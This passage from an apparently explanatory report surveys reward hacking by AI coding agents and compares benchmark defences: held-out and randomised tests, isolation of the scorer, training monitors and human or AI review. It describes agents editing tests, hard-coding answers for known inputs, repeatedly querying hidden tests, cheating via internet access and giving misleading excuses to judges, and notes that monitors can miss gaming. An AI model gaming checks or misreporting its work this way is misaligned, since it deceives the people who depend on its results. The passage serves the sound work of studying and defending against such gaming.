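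Models with more reinforcement learning tend to game more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and initial training, but reinforcement learning dominated R1-Zero's later training. In Thaman's tests, V3 gamed 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the rate rose by 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger on coding tasks than on others, perhaps because much of the training was on coding. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

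Gaming can also become a habit within one long session. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play text games that contained an exploit. The models often needed several games to discover it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend in gaming over time across all the models they tested, though Anthropic's newer reasoning models gamed less than its older ones. They warn that newer models also solve more of the problems without gaming, so gaming may now happen on harder tasks instead.

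### What each defence closes and leaves open

Held-out tests expose programs that recognise particular inputs. On the ordinary problems in *EvilGenie*, no program with hard-coded answers passed the held-out tests. But in three cases, Claude Code passed both the visible and the held-out tests with a shortcut that didn't work in general. The held-out tests were a random sample of the original tests, so they had the same gaps.

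Held-out tests are more useful if they check something that the visible tests don't. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, visible tests cover one feature at a time and held-out tests combine features. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its features didn't work together. Claude's C compiler, which agents had built without this benchmark, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of that gap came from the compiler's failure to reject invalid programs in the held-out tests.

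Moving more of these combined tests into the visible set doesn't reliably narrow the gap. It cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap on the compiler task by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues think richer tests help when the agent can do the work and lacks only the feedback.

Even good held-out tests have two weaknesses. A memorised solution passes them because it is correct. Hiding the test code also isn't enough if the agent can keep asking for results. One agent in *Building to the Test* ran the hidden tests 114 times. MirrorCode instead gives agents a separate set of visible tests to work with.

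If the tester draws random inputs after the agent submits its program, a lookup table is useless. The tester then needs a way to judge the new outputs, such as an output checker, a metamorphic relation or a reference program. The generator can still leave out whole features, as Csmith did, and a degenerate answer can pass on every input.

Isolating the scorer protects against an answer that reads or changes the tests. In Thaman's original setup, the grading scripts and some leftover data were in the same workspace as the task, which Thaman argues is common in public benchmarks. Thaman cut the gaming rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by moving files out of reach, protecting the grader, checking each step and varying the intermediate results. The honest success rate barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

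When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, gaming fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Performance on those tasks recovered when agents could read the tests but not change them. Agents could then no longer cheat by editing the tests, but they could still write programs that treated particular tests as special cases.

Isolation has to cover the internet too, as it does in ProgramBench. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. For three of the models, a majority of nine AI judges found cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so detecting cheating is a poor substitute for blocking access.

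None of this repairs a weak test, which accepts the same wrong answers on a sealed machine.

Adding a second check can help. Suppose two checks each accept 2% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, 0.04% of wrong answers pass both, but 19% of correct answers fail at least one. Under optimisation, the errors are unlikely to stay independent, because training favours answers that pass both checks. The checks therefore need to test different properties, as ternary partitioning and pivoted query synthesis do for databases.

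A second check can examine how the agent worked. The Qwen team repeated its training with a monitor that read each attempt's commands, web requests and file edits, and reduced the reward when it found a known shortcut. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed using a shortcut fell from 28.57% without the monitor to 0.56% with it, and the share that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Both runs used tests as the reward, so the tests don't explain the improvement. Test scores alone would have favoured the worse model, since the one trained without the monitor had a total pass rate of 68.8%, against 61.1% for the other.

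The 0.56% figure leaves out any shortcuts the monitor didn't recognise, because the monitor that shaped the training also counted the shortcuts. To catch more of them, the team had an AI reviewer look for new shortcuts after each stage of training and added these to the monitor's list. METR warned in 2025 that penalising the gaming a monitor detects could teach a model to game in ways the monitor misses. It suggested using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scorer and then fixing them.

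Language models vary in how well they detect gaming. On the ordinary problems in *EvilGenie*, the two best judges made no mistakes, but there were only 12 real cases to find. In *ImpossibleBench*, judges caught 86% to 89% of gaming on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In some of the cases they missed, the agent had given a plausible excuse. One agent said its change kept a program compatible with older versions, but the change did the opposite of what the task asked.

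Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody wrote a check for. Anyone who opened the single-file Angular program would have seen that it had no library. But people can't read everything, so what they find depends on how they choose what to read. METR compared two methods of choosing on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Picking out unusually high scores led to three real cases of gaming, and flags from a language model led to four, including two of the same cases. If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. The true number could be higher, because both methods may miss the same subtle cases.

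Reviewers also need to know the subject well enough to tell a clever improvement from a trick, and METR expects this to get harder as models become more capable.

The table compares how the main kinds of test stand up to each weakness without extra defences. All of them can also miss a requirement that nobody tests, such as the reusable library in *Building to the Test*.

| Kind of test | Memorised solutions | Special cases for known inputs | Degenerate answers | Handing the work to the oracle | Access to tests or scorer |
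|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests from a reference solution | Vulnerable, especially if they require unstated details | Vulnerable | Vulnerable if the tests are weak | Vulnerable if the answer can reach the expected results | Vulnerable |
| Comparison with a running program | Vulnerable if the model has seen the source code | Vulnerable if the inputs are fixed | Vulnerable if the inputs are weak | Vulnerable if the answer can reach the program | Vulnerable |
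| Check of one property or metamorphic relation | No advantage over other correct answers | Vulnerable if the inputs are fixed | Vulnerable | No separate program to use | Vulnerable |
| Output checker for the full specification | No advantage over other correct answers | Vulnerable if the inputs are fixed | Protected | Protected, unless it also uses a stored answer | Vulnerable |
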